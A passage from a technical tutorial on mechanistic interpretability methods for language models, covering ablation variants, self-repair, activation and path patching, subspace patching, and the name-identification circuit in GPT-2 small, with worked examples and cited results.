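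The drop does not show what the component computes, because a head that copies "Mary" and a head that supplies a constant can produce the same fall in the logit difference. It also doesn't show whether the component serves only this task. Ablating a previous-token head could harm many kinds of prediction. The analyst can check for this by making the same ablation on unrelated text. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the name task in GPT-2 small, measuring the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Removing the three name movers and eight heads that can stand in for them changed predictions on unrelated text by 0.09. Removing the name movers and eight random heads instead changed them by 0.24.

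### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson proved that no replacement independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than optimal ablation. If the replacement is random, its expected damage is an average over the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. The optimal constant $a^*$ also carries no information about the prompt, so any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

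They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, again on the name task.

| Method | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Resampling did more damage than mean ablation, even though each resampled vector is a real output of the component.

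Optimal ablation requires a training run for each component and task, and the quality of the constant depends on the prompts used to fit it. If "Mary" were the right answer on every prompt, the best constant could supply that answer, and a head that copies names would look unnecessary. Counterfactual replacement needs no training, but someone has to design a matched prompt for every example, which Li and Janson point out may be impossible for some tasks. Its replacement also depends on the original prompt, so it can leave useful information in place.

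*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, nevertheless bases its evaluations on counterfactual replacement and includes mean and optimal ablation as baselines. Mueller and colleagues favour counterfactual replacement because it gives each component only values that the component would have on some real input. Spoofing is still possible, since a realistic value can conflict with the activations around it.

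### When removal changes little

A component can matter even if removing it has no effect. Suppose two heads each pass the same name to a later layer, which needs it from only one of them. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the model answer incorrectly. In other cases, later components partly compensate for the removed one, which is called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured the change in the same logit. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct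 contribution, although it should have lowered it by at least that much, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later layer's direct contribution after the ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the team ablated attention layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from the MLPs, so at this depth the later layers compensated mostly by lowering the logit less, with little new support from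 other heads.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text. For models in the Pythia and GPT-2 families, they mostly used a million tokens of The Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

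Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of many late heads across model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. They think circuit discovery can often tolerate this, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. The errors will mainly affect borderline components.

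### How much is due to normalisation

Part of the repair in Rushing and Nanda's experiments needed no response from any later head or neuron. It came from a change in the final normalisation scale, $S$. A head that supports the correct token usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and reduces the scale to $S'$. Every remaining contribution then grows. For a head with nothing after it but the final normalisation,

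$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get this figure, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement. They also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the 30% is unsafe to quote without saying what it is a percentage of.

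A few neurons in the last MLP layer accounted for much of the remaining repair. These neurons usually lowered the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in that layer, the most active repairing neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

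Later work found a smaller role for normalisation in two settings. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed on the name task, the heads that stand in for the name movers kept about 80% of their increase in importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. They gave neurons values from the opposite answer, which need not shorten the residual stream as deletion does, so their figure does not contradict the earlier estimate for single heads on general text.

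### Dropout and other proposed causes

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed backup name movers because of dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero so that a network can't rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues consider this disproved, since their Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. Their result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still increase self-repair in models trained with it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, grew as GPT-2 small received further training on the name task. The paper offers dropout as part of the explanation but leaves testing this to future work.

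Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for opposition between layers without ablating anything. Over about 100,000 tokens, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and appeared by about a fifth of the way through. Interventions showed that a layer's correction grows with the strength of the previous layer's output.

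GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, in which case dropout prevents this kind of correction rather than causing it. Correction between adjacent layers also can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because that model doesn't show the correction.

Other explanations remain conjectural. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that can cope with the loss. Rushing and Nanda consider the iterative inference hypothesis, on which each layer reduces the error remaining in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If an early head fails to move a name, a later head that reads the stream could then move it. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. Against the hypothesis, previous-token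 and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

### Compensation that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components do not switch on when something fails. In their account, these components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation releases the opposition. They studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team set these neurons to a range of values and expressed each value $v$ as a dose:

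$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its counterpart with the opposite truth value, and $\Delta$ is the counterpart's activation minus the statement's own. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the true and false statements, and −1 sets it to the counterpart's value.

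Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version. On a scale where a dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged and −1 replaces it with the other version's activation, setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0 on both statements. Setting it to zero gives −2 on the true statement, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false version's activation would. On the false statement it gives +2, so zero ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 only on average, and the dose can be large when a pair's two activations are close together.

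If later components switched on only after a failure, their contributions should stay flat as the dose falls and then jump. Between +1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues found close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the correct verdict. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between. This is good evidence against a sudden switch on this task, but it covers a single token in one kind of question. The team also chose units whose output vectors favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

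On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Together, the eight backup heads directly added 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards.

### Ablating components together

Ablating components one at a time can miss a backup completely. Gong and colleagues proved that a silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when removed alone. They differ only after the main component has gone. Gong and colleagues therefore remove a known set $\mathcal{S}$ and score each other component $u$ by how much its importance grows:

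$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output.

As in Makou and colleagues' experiment, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29. With those heads as $\mathcal{S}$, the score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. To check that the backups were compensating, the team removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

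The method needs only two extra runs per candidate on each batch of prompts, but the analyst must already know which components to remove first. The evidence for it is weaker outside the name movers. In twelve tests on four kinds of circuit, the scores agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair eleven times, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

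## Activation patching: swapping activations between prompts

An activation carries many pieces of information, and ablation removes them all together. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for example, the activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, so only the information that differs between the two prompts changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of second prompt determines which parts of the model are located. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent the language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" locates the parts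 that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

### The procedure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The analyst repeats the third run for each component.

1. Run the model on the original prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and store the activations. Record the metric, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
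2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt, "The Louvre is in", and record the same metric.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value stored in step 1. This could be the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name. Everything later in the network computes on the altered value.
4. Normalise the change in the metric, so that 0 means that the swap did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the original behaviour:

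$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the original prompt, −4 on the counterfactual and +1 after the swap. The patching effect is (1 + 4)/(4 + 4), or about 0.63. A component that pushes the model away from the right answer has a negative patching effect.

Analysts usually display the scores as a grid, with one cell for each head or for each layer and position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to single heads or neurons once the search has narrowed.

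### An indirect effect through one component

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues took the idea from a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause has its effect (*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, 2020). In their example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, changing the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, the component is the mediator, and the metric is the outcome.

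Let $Y(p, q)$ be the metric when the model runs on prompt $p$ with one component set to its value from prompt $q$. If $o$ is the original prompt and $c$ the counterfactual, then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(o,o) - Y(c,c),$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(c,o) - Y(c,c) \quad\text{or}\quad Y(o,o) - Y(o,c).$$

The first version of the indirect effect puts the original activation into the counterfactual run. Dividing this effect by the total effect gives the patching effect defined above. The second version puts the counterfactual activation into the original run. Papers disagree about which version to call the "natural indirect effect", a term from statistics, so it is safer to state which run received the swap.

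In a study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues gave a worked example in which the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1, so changing one word raised it more than 90-fold. To measure how much of this effect passes through a given neuron, they ran the nurse prompt with that neuron set to its value on the man prompt. They also swapped the attention weights of heads in GPT-2 small on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Swapping ten heads was enough to match the effect of swapping all 144.

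In the same year, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts introduced the same operation under the name interchange intervention. Their line of work has the more demanding aim of testing whether a network behaves like a simpler causal model with named variables. The researcher matches each variable to an activation, swaps the activation, and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

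### Denoising and noising

Older papers call the original prompt "clean" and the counterfactual prompt "corrupted", which is why the two directions of patching are called denoising and noising. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into the counterfactual run to check whether the behaviour returns. Noising puts an activation from the counterfactual prompt into the original run to check whether the behaviour breaks.

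Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to show that the two can give different results. Components A and B both feed component C, and only C connects to the output. In one version, C needs the right signal from both A and B, while in the other, the right signal from either one is enough.

| Circuit | Direction | Swap A alone | Swap B alone | Swap C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Denoising | No effect | No effect | Restores the answer |
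| C = A AND B | Noising | Breaks the answer | Breaks the answer | Breaks the answer |
| C = A OR B | Denoising | Restores the answer | Restores the answer | Restores the answer |
| C = A OR B | Noising | No effect | No effect | Breaks the answer |

Noising finds all three components of the AND circuit, and denoising finds all three of the OR circuit. In transformers, a head that depends on an earlier head's output can produce the AND pattern, and a head with a backup can produce the OR pattern.

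Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Whether an activation is necessary or sufficient depends on the rest of the network during the swap. In the OR circuit, for example, A contributes but is not necessary.

Sufficiency is just as easy to misread. Successful denoising shows that the deciding information passes through the restored activation, but the model may still need everything before it. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and the counterfactual prompt consists of random words. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to restore the answer, because that activation was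 computed using the head's output on the original prompt. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the neuron still has no "Peace" to combine with "Nobel".

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the gap between the two directions and call it the interaction:

$$\text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect} = Y(o,o) - Y(o,c) - Y(c,o) + Y(c,c).$$

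If the metric is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, the interaction for A is +1 in the AND circuit and −1 in the OR circuit. For real heads, the interaction varies on a continuous scale. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these values in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs from the name task, with three unrelated names in each counterfactual. Restoring head 9.9, one of the name movers, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Noising the same head lowered it by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop of any head.

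Nine earlier heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the reverse. They all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but their denoising effects were close to zero. This makes sense because the counterfactual contains no "Mary" for a later head to copy, even when the analyst restores the signal that "John" occurred twice. But the sign of the interaction doesn't identify a head's role, because the two negative name movers, which push towards the wrong name, also have positive interactions and don't fit the AND pattern.

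The size of the interaction depends on how different the prompts are. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output from one prompt to the other, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the component through the residual stream. Then, if the metric is a smooth function of the residual stream,

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives, which measures how far the later layers depart from a straight-line response. Similar prompts make both changes small. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of heads under noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual exchanged the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the second figure was 0.15. With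 a counterfactual that changes a lot, an analyst who runs only one direction can end up with a very different list of components.

### Path patching: separating direct from indirect effects

Like ablation, an ordinary swap measures a head's direct and indirect effects together. If swapping head A's activation changes the answer, A may pass a signal to a later head B, which writes the answer. Or A may write the answer itself, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases. Path patching can distinguish them because it lets the swapped value reach only a chosen receiver.

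Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for the name task. Their procedure has four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sending head set to its counterfactual value and every other head held at its original value. Record the activation that the receiver would have on this altered input.
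4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sending head's direct effect on the logits. If the receiver is a later head, or only that head's query, key or value input, the result is the sending head's effect through that connection. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route through a third head. The MLP layers still recompute in step 3, so this "direct" effect includes routes through MLPs and can differ from the result of direct logit attribution.

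Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Writing the input separately for each path gives

$$\text{output} = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

There are four paths, and in an ordinary run all four copies of $x$ are the same prompt. To test the claim that only some paths matter, the analyst gives the original prompt to those paths and the counterfactual to the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score the claim by

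$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{average error with only the claimed paths intact}}{\text{average error with no path intact}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

They used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. According to that account, an induction head's query and value inputs depend only on the token at the position each is computed from, and its key input depends only on a previous-token head. On their scale, 0% means the account does no better than cutting every path through the two induction heads. When they restricted one input at a time, the account explained 64% for the value, 49% for the query and about 53% for the key. With all three restricted, it explained 28%.

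Some first-layer heads attend to their own position and write a transformed copy of the current token into the residual stream. The induction heads might read that copy too. Adding these paths raised the value figure to 86% and the query figure to 73%, but the key figure to only 56%. The combined figure was then 49%. The paths in the standard account are real in this model, but about half of the effect still depended on other paths.

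### How the choice of counterfactual changes the answer

Some researchers avoid writing a matched prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, as in the original version of causal tracing, a method for locating facts. Zhang and Nanda compared this with token replacement, which swaps the key word for a similar one. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject. The scores had a clear peak around layer 16 with Gaussian noise, but a much weaker one with token replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

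Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. On the original prompts of the name task, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. When the counterfactual replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they attended just as clearly to "John", which was now the right answer. Under noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

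The team then restored four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (normalised score 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable word of the same length exists.

The results also depend on which tokens the analyst replaces. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching with the logit difference as the metric detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause, almost every variant of the method found all three. Similarly, in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results, one induction head ranks second under noising when the counterfactual uses three unrelated names. When the counterfactual only exchanges the names, none of the circuit's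 four induction heads reaches the top 26, even though noising and denoising agree best on that counterfactual.

### How the choice of metric changes the answer

Probability is a poor metric for finding components that work against the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the average probability of the original answer was 0.03. Restoring a harmful component could not lower it by more than that, because a probability can't be negative. They counted a head as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant a score below −0.027. Head 11.10, one of the negative name movers, scored −0.022 and was missed. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer was 0.0005 before any patching, and both negative name movers were missed. The logit difference detected both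 heads in both experiments.

The same increase in a logit also changes probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.1% to about 0.7%, but raises one of 27% to about 73%. A component may therefore appear decisive because other components have already made the answer nearly the top prediction. In GPT-2 XL, with token replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the total MLP effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Measuring probability therefore makes the claim that factual recall takes place mainly at the last subject token look much stronger.

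The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose it is +3 on the original prompt and −3 on the counterfactual, where the other answer has the higher logit. A swap that only damages the model, leaving the two logits equal, brings the difference to 0 and gets a normalised score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. They still trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but computing several metrics takes little extra work once the model has run.

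### Patching a subspace

An activation can encode several things in different directions, so a whole head or MLP layer is often too coarse a unit. Subspace patching swaps only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. For a single direction, given by a unit vector $v$, noising changes the activation $a_o$ on the original prompt to

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_o + (v \cdot a_c - v \cdot a_o)\, v,$$

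where $a_c$ is the activation on the counterfactual. Researchers often find $v$ with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose swap has the intended effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a swap can succeed along a direction the model does not use. Their example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

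Now we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the disconnected value $h_1$ with the dormant value $h_2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the right answer for the input 5 without changing $h_3$, because the difference in $h_1$ activates $h_2$.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction encoding that order at the last token, first in the hidden neurons of MLP layer 8 and then in the residual stream after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from MLP layer 8. The table gives the average percentage fall in the logit difference, where a value above 100% means that the wrong name ended up with the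 higher logit.

| What the swap replaced | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of an MLP direction has no effect on the layer's output. Many such directions exist because the layer compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 dimensions. The residual stream has no strictly disconnected directions, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of its direction that the three name movers' queries do not read. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, whereas the MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

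In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to $h_3$ in the small network, the direction that both sides consider correct. Raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the $h_3$ direction partly overlaps with a disconnected one. Removing the overlap leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test. Wu and colleagues argue that real activations will usually vary along disconnected directions to some extent, and that such overlap is a property of the network's geometry.

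They also object that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. In their own work, swaps that matched a causal model gave the predicted answer around 85% of the time, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in the original paper, arguing that several components often share a task, so one that moves the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

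The reply shows that losing most of the effect after removing the disconnected part is not enough to dismiss a direction. Comparison with the whole layer gives better evidence. Swapping the MLP's entire activation did not push the model towards the wrong name, so any effect along the learned direction must cancel against the rest of the layer when both change together. This indicates that the layer does not normally pass on the order of the names, although the hidden structure may still be a discovery, as Wu and colleagues would call it. Comparing a subspace swap with a swap of the whole component takes one more run and helps avoid mistaking such structure for something the component normally does.

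### One contrast, one part at a time

Patching misses whatever the two prompts share. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond to the particular leader, but not one that indicates the answer should be a country. Further tests are needed to show whether the result holds for other kinds of sentence, and scores can vary between inputs of the same kind.

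A high patching score, like a performance drop under ablation, does not show what a component computes. To tell whether a head copies the name "Mary" or signals that the right name comes first in the sentence, the analyst has to vary the name and its position separately in new counterfactual prompts, or examine what the head reads and writes. *Weight Patching* (2026) also distinguishes the place where information takes effect during a run from the parameters that are its source. A component that gathers signals from many earlier ones can score highly in activation patching even if the ability comes from weights in other components.

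As with ablation, testing components one at a time doesn't measure their joint effect. Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together under Gaussian noise, and the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 heads of the name circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so their combined effect favoured the correct name. But it raised the difference by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised, so in that case their combined effect favoured the wrong name. Single-head scores cannot reveal this reversal. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296 patched runs for each pair of prompts, and larger groups soon become too numerous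 to test.

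## A full analysis: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used path patching, attention patterns, ablation and checks on the heads' weights to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. On these prompts, the model's logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name. They concluded that the model roughly lists the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains, using 26 attention heads in seven classes. The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head nodes, counting each head at each token position as a separate node.

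| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals where the name occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals where the name occurred before |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Second "John" | Steers later heads away from "John" |
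| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Varies | Supports "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits. At each stage they used path patching to find the heads that feed into the ones they had already identified. The counterfactual prompt contained three unrelated names. They then examined what the new heads attend to and what they write to the residual stream.

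### From the logits to the name movers

The first round of path patching measured each head's direct effect on the logits at the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused the largest drops in the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it substantially, so those two heads normally lower the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's.

Wang and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of the first three heads to find out how they support "Mary". On average, the heads put an attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". Across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). This suggested that the heads copy whatever name they attend to.

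The team's second check used the weights, so it did not depend on where the heads attended. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. The copy score is the share of cases in which that name's logit is among the five highest. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head, and the team called them name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. With the sign of the matrix reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

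### From the queries to the S-inhibition heads

A name mover copies the name it attends to, so the choice between Mary and John depends on its attention. The keys at the first two names cannot determine the choice, because GPT-2 small cannot attend to later tokens and neither name has been repeated at that point. The team therefore patched paths into the name movers' queries at the last token. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a large effect through these paths. When the team patched all four together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The four heads therefore normally reduce attention to the subject, which is why they are called S-inhibition heads.

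The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues proposed that the heads pick up a token signal there, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which indicates where that name first occurred. To separate the two signals, the team ran the model on altered sentences and patched the four heads' outputs from those runs into the original run. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", reverses the position signal but keeps the same repeated name. Using random names in the same order keeps the position signal but makes the token signal uninformative. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

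| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. For example, with a reversed position signal and the original name, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value is −0.99. The position signal has more than twice the influence of the token signal.

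It is less clear exactly what the position signal encodes. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening, and the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal does not depend on the name's absolute position. They suspect that it encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Makelov and colleagues describe its dominant part as an instruction not to attend to the first name or not to attend to the second. Neither the longer opening nor swapping the names can distinguish these descriptions, because the first leaves both the distance and the order unchanged and the second changes both.

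### From the values to the duplicate-token and induction heads

The S-inhibition heads carry information about the first "John" without attending to it, so an earlier head must have brought that information to the second "John". Wang and colleagues patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values, and found the largest effects through the values. Of the four heads that stood out, 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John".

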